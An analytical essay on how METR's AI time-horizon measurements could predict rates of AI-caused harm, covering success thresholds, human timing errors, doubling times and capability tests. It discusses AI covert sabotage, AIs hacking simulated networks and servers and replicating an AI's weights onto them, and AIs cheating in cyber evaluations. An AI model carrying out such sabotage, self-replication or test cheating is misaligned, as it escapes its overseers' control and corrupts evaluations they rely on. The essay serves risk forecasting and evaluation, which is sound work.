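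When an attacker goes after many different targets, each target is a new task. An attacker who tries 100 companies with a 10% chance at each will break into about ten, so the 10% horizon is relevant to that harm. With a β of 0.6, the 10% horizon is about 13 times the 50% horizon. For an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it is about 150 hours, five times as long as the longest task in TH1.1.

High success-rate thresholds suit harmful campaigns that a single failure would end, such as covert sabotage that leads to an investigation once someone notices it. In such a campaign, an AI with a 50% success rate completes one operation on average before it fails. At 80% it completes four, and at 99% it completes 99. High thresholds also suit long operations in which every step must succeed. If an operation has ten equally difficult steps, the AI needs a success rate of about 93% on each to have an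 even chance of completing it.

Still, requiring a 99% success rate before taking such a threat seriously would be too strict. METR's skilled testers failed about half of their 1.5-hour tasks, and human intruders do serious damage without being nearly perfect. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that using the same success rate for every task length probably understates how fast AIs are approaching human level. For sabotage or intrusion, an analyst could instead compare the AI's success rate with a skilled person's on tasks of the same length.

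Accidents in routine work depend on failures on tasks much shorter than the horizon, where the curves disagree most. Suppose people give 15-minute tasks to an AI with a 12-hour horizon. The half-life model predicts that it fails 1.4% of them, while METR's curve predicts 3.4% with a β of 0.6 and 9% with a β of 0.41. Running the AI on a few hundred ordinary 15-minute tasks would give a better estimate of the failure rate than any of these predictions, and could also show how many failures do damage.

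For misbehaviour that takes little skill, the harm gives no reason to prefer a particular success threshold. The 50% horizon is the sensible default because it depends least on the choice of fitted curve. The analyst should choose the threshold before looking at the risk data, since trying several and keeping the best fit would make the relation look stronger than it is.

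## The human completion times behind the scale

METR's scale depends on how long its tasks take people, and both the measured and the estimated times can be wrong. An error in a task's time puts that task in the wrong place on the scale, which can affect the horizon of every AI that attempts it.

### How METR times people

METR pays contractors to attempt its tasks. They work in the same fields as the tasks and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended a university in the world's top 100. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AIs and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It also records their screens and voices so that reviewers can spot cheating, such as using a forbidden AI tool. The original paper by Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts, which took people 2,529 hours in total.

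METR times the single-step tasks differently, because its usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. METR's own employees do these tasks in a web app that starts the clock only after they have read the general instructions.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task on TH1.1 typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, which gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours, or 25% higher. METR's note on the measure's limitations also gives about 25% as the typical difference.

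Contractors succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts at the HCAST tasks in the original suite. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because many had causes that wouldn't apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's value. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR got one of these values. No contractor completed the contributor's task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the playtester both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor vouches for the playtester's honesty but is uneasy about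 the incentive, and distrusts the estimated times in general.

### Contractors and people who know the code

Kwa and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge affects human times by comparing contractors with maintainers on real issues from METR's own code. The maintainers were employees who look after that code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as they did. Three issues took a maintainer 5 minutes each, but took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution scored 0.25 out of 1.

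The contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques the code relied on. Even on METR's ordinary tasks, which need little background, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted the same issues, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue, which involved writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. The AIs never fully solved it in about 30 runs. At the time, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so it should have managed most tasks that really were five minutes long. But the AIs had trouble for a different reason from the contractors. They knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the codebase.

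METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. This matters when an analyst uses a horizon to judge a particular threat. Suppose an employee who knows a company's software could sabotage it in two hours, but a contractor might need 10 to 36 hours. On METR's curve with a β of 0.6, an AI with a two-hour horizon would then have an 8% to 20% chance of success, instead of the 50% implied by the employee's time.

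Prior knowledge seems to save a roughly fixed amount of time. On each of METR's four issues, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer. That gap is large compared with a five-minute fix but would be small compared with a two-day project.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to open-source software, shows a similar pattern. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had entered 3.9 minutes for each of four fixes in the "under 15 minutes" group, but its contractors took 33 minutes on average, about eight times as long. On two fixes from the "one to four hours" group, they took about 2 hours 12 minutes, close to the 2 hours METR had entered.

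This difference spreads horizons over a wider range on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's suite. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's suite, while o1 has 51 minutes and 39 minutes. Across the six AIs with both horizons, one doubling on METR's suite corresponds to about two doublings on SWE-bench Verified, so a k of 0.5 on METR's scale would be about 0.25 on SWE-bench Verified's. Prior knowledge may explain only part of this, because the tasks differ as well as the human times.

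A uniform stretch of the scale, harmless by itself, accounts for 87% of the variation in the six log horizons on SWE-bench Verified. But GPT-4o's horizon there is nearly three times as long as the stretch implies, which would raise its predicted rate by about 30% if k is 0.25.

### Witkin's criticism of the sample

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer in January 2026, argues that METR's human completion times are too poor to support meaningful conclusions about AI progress. METR recruited the 140 people it timed on HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks. They attempted about four tasks each, which left roughly three successful timings per task. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalise about how long tasks take "humans" from so few people, all from one social network.

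Witkin also objects to how the contractors were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work meant more money. They could also earn a bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest on a task, but only one person could win the speed bonus. Witkin concludes that most people still had a financial reason to go slowly. Witkin thinks the comparison with maintainers makes it almost certain that the times are too long.

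METR did not comment before the article came out. Its January 2026 note on limitations addresses some of the same issues without mentioning Witkin. In it, one of the original paper's main authors concedes that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. The author writes that applying one convention consistently mattered most.

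Witkin is right that METR's sample can't establish how long a task takes a typical software engineer. A risk regression doesn't need that, because it uses human times only to place AIs on a common scale. Hourly pay is also a weaker incentive to work slowly than it looks, because an hour spent dawdling pays no more than an hour spent on the next task, which comes with its own bonuses. Kwa and colleagues' account of people giving up early suggests that many contractors were keen to move on.

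A more serious objection is that the errors may differ between short and long tasks. Witkin suspects that specialists would speed up the long tasks most, since very short tasks can't be done much faster. METR's scale would then exaggerate how fast AIs are improving. The comparisons with maintainers and with SWE-bench Verified suggest the opposite, because the gap was largest on the shortest tasks. But they cover only a handful of tasks, and knowing a codebase is different from being a specialist. Someone who writes graphics-processor code for a living might well finish one of METR's eight-hour tasks in two hours.

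In the comments at Transformer, a reader objected that the graph clearly contains some signal. Witkin answered that people should learn nothing from it, because it is too noisy to show how fast AIs are improving.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

METR calculates its error bars as if the human times were exact, as Witkin points out. ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption in a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, and included the uncertainty from the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks with only an estimated time when calculating the horizons and doubling times.

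The horizons' confidence intervals widen by only 14%. If that applies on the log scale, a factor-of-2 error in either direction becomes a factor of about 2.2. Witkin had predicted enormous confidence intervals for the human times, and for a single task they are wide. If people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3 (one standard deviation), three timings give a 95% range of about a factor of 2.6 either way. Averaging over 100 such tasks shrinks the error to about 10%, though it would be somewhat larger in practice because each contractor timed several tasks.

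Counting failed attempts has a larger effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up on a task after three hours would have needed longer than that to finish it, so leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. The true correction is probably smaller, since METR says many failures had little to do with the task's difficulty.

The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, which is strong evidence against Witkin's claim that the noise hides the pace of improvement. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the hard tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could change.

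### What the errors do to a risk regression

People paid by the hour may work slowly, the recruits may be unusually able, and the choice of average influences the completion times. If these factors affect short and long tasks equally, they change only the intercept. The same is true of the systematic error that ErnestScribbler tested, a factor of 2.3, equal to the spread between people.

Errors that grow with task length change the slope. METR mostly stopped contractors at eight hours, according to the HCAST contributor, so only people who finish within eight hours contribute a time. If people's times again differ by a factor of 2.3, a task that takes the median person one hour would get a recorded time of about 59 minutes, a four-hour task about 3 hours, and an eight-hour task about 4 hours 10 minutes. Giving the hardest tasks to the strongest people would compress the scale further.

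METR argues that even an error of this kind would have little effect on the doubling time, because the lengths of its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the times for the longest tasks were off by a factor of three relative to those for the shortest, and the error grew steadily in between, each doubling on the scale would be wrong by about 12%. In a risk regression, k would change by a similar amount and the predictions would hardly change.

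An error that changes suddenly at some task length is more dangerous. Only five of TH1.1's 31 longest tasks have measured times, and Cotra says the guessed times for long tasks are one reason the latest horizons are so noisy. Playtesters who earn more for reporting more hours might inflate the estimates at the same task lengths where the eight-hour limit lowers the measured times. If inflated estimates doubled only the newest AI's horizon, its predicted rate would be about 40% too high with a k of 0.5. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related concern that wrong lengths for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

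Random errors in individual tasks' completion times mostly average out, but less so at the top of the scale. Averaging over five tasks reduces an error of a factor of 2.6 per task to a factor of about 1.5. Random errors also flatten the success curve, because some hard tasks end up among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. This shortens an AI's 80% horizon relative to its 50% horizon.

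A risk analyst would therefore benefit most from more human timings of long tasks. If three people each spent eight hours on every one of the 26 untimed long tasks, the work would take 624 hours, about a quarter of the time that people spent on the original paper's tasks. At $50 to $100 an hour, that would cost $31,000 to $62,000 before bonuses. The real cost would be higher, because some of these tasks take much longer than eight hours and contractors often fail long tasks.

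## How fast the horizon grows

METR's estimates of how fast horizons grow are more reliable than its estimates of any single horizon, because most errors in the human completion times affect old and new AIs alike. This table gives the horizons of some leading AIs.

| AI | Released | 50% horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | TH1.1 |
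| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | TH1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | TH1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | TH2 |

The TH1.1 values are from January 2026, except Opus 4.6's, which includes METR's March correction. METR's public plot on TH1.1 ended in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and included no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on the day it published the Mythos Preview result.

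### Estimates of the doubling time

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The estimate depends on the task suite and on which AIs are in the fit.

| AIs in the fit | Suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 AIs, 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times |
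| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Up to November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first row is from Kwa and colleagues' original paper, the next four are from METR's release notes for TH1.1, and the last is from Kinniment and colleagues. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. METR did not run any AI from before 2023 on TH1.1. When it combined the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the newer measurements, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

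Later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both suites. On TH1, the estimate falls to 109 days for AIs released since 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress in 2025 was still well short of the very fast pace that had seemed possible, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August.

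After TH1.1 came out, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new data, calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent AIs. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had sped up progress by rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and that they couldn't keep doing so once reinforcement learning made up a large share of the total. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the slowdown had not begun by November 2026.

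The pace also depends on the success threshold. A commenter on the same post noticed that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3. The published figures fit this observation, since from o3 to Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon doubled about every 3.3 months and the 80% horizon about every 5.4 months (o3 was measured on TH1 and Opus 4.6 on TH1.1). Opus 4.6's unusually shallow success curve accounts for much of the difference, so its 50% horizon probably overstates recent growth.

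### The shape of the trend

METR compared several kinds of curve in its original paper, using AIs released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

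Exponential growth in the horizon means that ability on the suite rises by about the same amount each month, because METR's log horizons match Rasch abilities almost exactly. This makes the exponential growth less surprising than it may seem.

Since that comparison, the estimated doubling time has shortened, which a single exponential can't explain. Growth may have switched to a faster exponential around 2024, or each doubling may take less time than the one before. Moss argues that METR's data can't distinguish between such trajectories.

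Two different growth curves pass through both GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubles every 4.6 months on the first curve, while on the second the first doubling takes 6.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Between those dates the curves are never more than a factor of 1.7 apart, which is within the margin of error for a single AI. By February 2027 the first curve reaches 74 hours and the second reaches about 470 hours, on its way to becoming infinite in June 2028.

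Measuring more AIs would help to distinguish the curves, but only if METR used a suite with enough long tasks. The curves diverge fastest at the top of the range, where the horizon estimates are least reliable and METR has had to change suites.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that horizons can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same, and describes horizons as a poor tool for studying explosive growth. Cotra explains how this could happen. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts. If AIs could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects into pieces of that size, they might make progress on projects of any length. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One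 of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed instead measuring a task by how long a large team would need.

A risk regression would become unreliable long before the horizon became infinite. If k is positive, the predicted rate approaches infinity as the horizon does, even though the AI's ability to do harm has increased only modestly. By then, a Rasch ability or an ECI score would be a safer covariate.

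### Horizons converted from the ECI

When METR has not measured an AI's horizon, some forecasters estimate it from the AI's ECI score. They fit a line relating ECI scores to log horizons for AIs that have both, then use it to convert the new AI's score to a horizon. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that the ECI can score both weak and strong AIs because it combines benchmarks of different difficulty.

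Small errors in the line or the score become large errors in the horizon. Suppose, hypothetically, that every 4 ECI points correspond to one doubling. An AI that scores 12 points above one with a 10-hour horizon would then have an estimated horizon of 80 hours. If each doubling really takes 5 points at this level, the correct horizon is about 53 hours. If the new AI's score is also 4 points too high, the correct horizon is about 30 hours. Developers sometimes calculate their own scores. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores relative to Epoch AI's.

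Conversion is least reliable for the newest AIs, where it is also most tempting. TH1.1 can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a line fitted to its data has to be extrapolated. The converted horizons also seem far too long as a guide to work inside AI companies. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that converted 80% horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

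Converting ECI scores to time horizons doesn't improve a risk regression. A converted horizon is the same score in different units, so an analyst who converts every AI's score gets the same predictions as from the ECI itself. Mixing converted and measured horizons is worse, because an AI that is unusually good at software for its ECI score would get a longer horizon if METR had tested it than if its score were converted. If many of the AIs lack a measured horizon, the analyst should use the ECI for all of them.

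### From growth in the horizon to growth in risk

If a risk rate follows the power law with exponent k and the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months

rate = current rate × 2^(k × t/D)

The rate therefore doubles every D/k months. If k is 0.5, the rate doubles every 14 months when the horizon doubles every 7 months, and every 7.2 months when the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The table gives the factor by which the rate changes in a year.

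| k | D = 7 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |

These factors multiply the rate per unit of exposure, so total harm grows faster if people also use AIs more. For a propensity, the factor multiplies the odds. With k at 0.5 and D at 3.6 months, an AI lineage that misbehaves on 20% of its opportunities today would reach about 44% in a year and 72% in two.

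An error in k matters more the faster horizons grow. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year. An analyst who uses a k of 0.5 when the true value is 0.75 would then predict a rate that is too low by a factor of 1.8 after one year and 3.2 after two. If the horizon doubles every 7 months, the prediction would be too low by a factor of only 1.3 after one year.

Uncertainty about k usually matters more than uncertainty about the doubling time. If k is exactly 0.5, METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 on TH1.1, 107 to 161 days, means that the rate grows by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 per year. In the invented example with 10 and 20 harmful events, k ranged from -0.05 to 1.05. With the doubling time fixed at 131 days, the change in the rate over a year could then be anywhere from a 9% fall to a 7.6-fold increase.

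The doubling time and k also have to come from the same suite. A k of 0.5 on TH1, where horizons since 2023 double every 165 days, means the rate doubles every 330 days. On TH1.1, the same data would give a k of about 0.4 and a doubling time of 131 days, so the rate would still double about every 330 days. An analyst who combined the old k with the new doubling time would get 262 days and wrongly conclude that risk was growing faster, when only METR's tasks had changed.

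Harms outside software may follow a slower trend. METR found in 2025 that horizons on software and reasoning benchmarks were doubling every two to six months, but that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was growing by only about 0.6 doublings a year. With a k of 0.5, a rate tied to driving ability would change by a factor of about 1.2 in a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a benchmark run without external tools, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

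### When the pace changes

A forecast based on the date assumes that progress continues at its past pace. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated METR's trend and predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. By November the best public AIs had reached about a working week on TH2. If TH2's scale is comparable, Cotra's first forecast was too low, and the second now looks too high.

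A risk forecast based on the date is subject to such errors. In the earlier invented example, the horizon grew from 2 to 8 hours between January 2025 and January 2026, and harmful events rose from 10 to 20 per 10,000 runs. Suppose progress then becomes twice as fast, so that the best AI of January 2027 has a horizon of 128 hours instead of 32. The date equation still predicts 40 events, while the horizon equation, with a k of 0.5, predicts 80. The analyst can calculate the second figure once someone measures the new AI's horizon, without having foreseen the change of pace.

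The horizon equation can also fail if something else that affects risk changes with the date rather than with the horizon. Suppose harm is proportional to the horizon, but better safeguards halve it every year. In 2025 the horizon quadrupled and the safeguards halved the harm, so the rate doubled, as observed. In 2026 the horizon grows sixteenfold while the safeguards again halve the harm, and the rate rises to 160. The horizon equation's prediction is closer than the date equation's, but it is still off by a factor of two because the estimate of k included the effect of the safeguards.

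In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made this possibility more pressing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AIs doing AI research. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). One of these forecasters had previously given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029.

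The main published evidence is an internal version of the ECI, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the case. Cotra, who also had no access to the redacted evidence, considered the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

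METR's public horizons do not show a speed-up of that size. If log horizons rose linearly with the ECI, doubling the ECI's pace would halve the horizon's doubling time. Halving the 89 days estimated for AIs since 2024 gives about 45 days. At that rate, the longest horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to roughly 1,500 hours in a year. The 3.6-month trend gives 54 hours, much closer to the working week that METR measured. The change of suite may hide some of the acceleration, and one company's pace may differ from the industry's. Even so, these figures are a reason not to convert a speed-up in the ECI directly into a speed-up in the horizon when analysing risk.

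Unreleased AIs explain another part of the gap. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public AIs alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal AIs are included. METR publishes horizons only for public AIs, so its series can lag behind what developers use internally. If a company's best internal AI is four months ahead of the public frontier, a 3.6-month doubling time would make its horizon about 2.2 times as long. With a k of 0.5, that AI's predicted rate would be about 1.5 times as high. Estimating the risk from AIs that developers run in-house therefore requires horizons measured before release.

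## Tests of harmful capability and expert estimates built on them

If the time horizon predicts any kind of risk, it should predict harmful capability best, because many harmful tasks need the same skills as METR's tasks. Evaluators can measure harmful capability directly by telling an AI to attack a simulated target or copy an AI onto another computer, but these tests don't measure propensity.

### Attacks on simulated company networks

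The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AIs can break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest range so far, a well-secured company network with no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

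The conditions favoured the AIs. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the AI a head start.

Other hacking tests showed smaller gains between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks.

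| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10-fold |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9-fold |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | no finite estimate |

The jump on Zero Energy may be less exceptional than it looks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the increase in the odds would start at about 12-fold, not far above the increase on the easy FrontierCyber challenges. The runs also repeated a single task, and repeats tend to have the same result, so 11 successes on one network are much weaker evidence than successes on 11 different networks. If each task in a large set switches from never solved to always solved at a different level of ability, the average success rate rises gradually,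 as it did in Irregular's tests.

### Why long attacks succeed late

An AI attacking a network must get through a series of stages, and failing at any one of them can end the attack. If an attack requires success at ten independent stages, an AI that completes each stage 70% of the time completes the whole attack only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). At 95% per stage, it completes the attack about 60% of the time.

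The next table relates this to the horizon, assuming that each stage takes a skilled person two hours and that the AIs follow METR's success curve with a β of 0.6.

| Horizon | Success per stage | Success on all ten stages | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 0.1% | |
| 4 hours | 65% | 1.3% | 13-fold |
| 8 hours | 77% | 7% | 5.7-fold |
| 16 hours | 86% | 22% | 3.0-fold |
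| 32 hours | 92% | 42% | 1.9-fold |
| 64 hours | 95% | 62% | 1.5-fold |

A power law can't fit this pattern, because k would have to fall from 3.7 between the first two rows to about 0.6 between the last two. The log-odds equation fits better, but its slope also falls, from 2.6 to 0.8 per doubling. A log-odds line through the true rates of the first two AIs would predict 68% for the AI with the 16-hour horizon, about three times its true rate.

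An analyst would rarely know those first two rates. If evaluators ran each AI ten times, they would have an 88% chance of seeing no successes from the AI with the 4-hour horizon and a 47% chance of seeing none from the one with the 8-hour horizon. They might conclude that nothing was changing, even though the chance of success had grown about 70-fold.

Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting finished runs. An older AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, 38% more, and finished in 3 of its 10 runs.

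METR's fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 42% chance of completing a 20-hour task, so its general horizon overpredicted its performance on this range. Its hacking horizon may have been shorter than its general one, or this range may have been unusually hard for its length. One range isn't enough to tell which.

AIs also differ less on separate hacking tasks than on the full attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports pass rates from 48.6% to 71.4% for the four AIs that AISI tested on expert-level tasks. Only the top two, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, had finished The Last Ones.

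However, a chain of one-shot stages doesn't explain a result like GPT-6 Astra's. To have even a 50% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row, an AI needs a 94% success rate on the whole attack, or 99.4% per stage. With the assumptions in the table, that would take a horizon of about 700 hours, but GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week.

Retries offer a better explanation. When no defender is watching, an AI that fails at a stage can usually try something else. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the AI gets ten tries per stage, it passes a stage 65% of the time and completes the attack 1.4% of the time. If each try has a 40% chance, it passes a stage 99.4% of the time and completes the attack 94% of the time. With a β of 0.6, going from 10% to 40% takes about three doublings of the horizon. Real retries are less independent than this, so the true effect is smaller. Even so, steady progress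 could make the rate of completed attacks rise almost suddenly.

The size of the step therefore depends on how many tries evaluators allow. AISI found that raising the limit on an AI's computing power changes both its measured capability and how fast frontier AIs seem to improve. Analysts comparing AIs on a range should use the same limit for all of them. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so reviewers have to check that an AI that passed actually carried out the attack.

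### Self-replication

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AIs could break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI there. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), so they copied Qwen, an open-weight AI. The targets were easy, with a single weakness and no defences. The table shows the results for four of the AIs alongside their time horizons on TH1.1. It leaves out GPT-5.4, which METR has also measured.

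| AI | 50% horizon | Successful replications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 29 of 36 | 81% |

Success tends to rise with the horizon. The rank correlation is 0.8, although four AIs in random order would give a correlation at least that high about one time in six. When the log-odds equation is fitted to all four, the odds of success rise roughly tenfold with each doubling of the horizon, but only about 2.5-fold if Opus 4.6 is left out.

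Opus 4.6 is also a good test of prediction, because it was the latest of the four models and had the longest horizon. A line fitted to the other three predicts a success rate of 26%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 78% that accounts only for the uncertainty from small counts. The actual rate was 81%, just above that range. An analyst using this line would have predicted the direction correctly but badly underestimated the risk.

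The results for each stage show why the success rate jumped. All three Claude models broke into the server in nearly every run. Opus 4 then transferred the weights in only 8 of 35 runs. Opus 4.5 usually managed the transfer and started the copied AI in 26 runs, but the copy answered requests in only 6 of them. Opus 4.6 started the copy in 34 runs, and it answered requests in 29. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 at that last stage alone, its overall success rate would have been about 60% instead of 16%.

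Evaluators can't tell from a general time horizon that one stage is holding an AI back. If they had tested each stage separately, they would have known that Opus 4.5 needed only one improvement to succeed often. They couldn't have known when it would come, but they would have had good reason to distrust a smooth extrapolation.

The developer seems to matter as well. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 both came out in November 2025, but GPT-5.1 succeeded in none of 85 runs and Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37, a difference too large to attribute to chance. OpenAI's next model in the study, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 12 of 36. A regression with a separate intercept for each developer would need many more AIs than these.

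AISI's own replication tests show slower growth. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the best AI from early 2023 an average success rate below 5% across 11 replication tasks, while two AIs exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The longest horizon METR had measured doubled about six times over that period, so the odds of success grew by a factor of at least 1.8 per doubling. AISI tested the tasks separately, which avoids the sudden rise in success that occurs when an AI must complete every task in a chain. The comparison uses only two dates, so anything else that changed between 2023 and 2025 could explain the growth equally well.

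Some dangerous capabilities appear well before AIs can complete long tasks. The same AISI report found that AIs overtook biologists with PhDs on open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, when the longest horizons were under ten minutes. In another study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. When the harm comes from a person acting on an AI's advice, the person does the long task and the AI only has to answer short questions, so a knowledge test is probably a better covariate than time horizon for that kind of harm.

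### Using capability results to judge risk

Developers often turn capability results into a yes-or-no judgement. OpenAI rates an AI "Critical" for hacking if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. AISI concluded that the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. A time horizon could help a developer forecast when an AI will cross such a threshold, but the tests above show that the forecast might easily be off by a model generation.

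METR tends to prioritize measuring AIs when the results feed into an assessment of risks from autonomous AI. That makes sense given its limited staff, but it means that any regression on published horizons uses a sample of AIs selected partly for their perceived relevance to risk. Some AIs are missing from that sample, including GPT-5.5, one of the first two to finish The Last Ones.

### Asking experts what a score means

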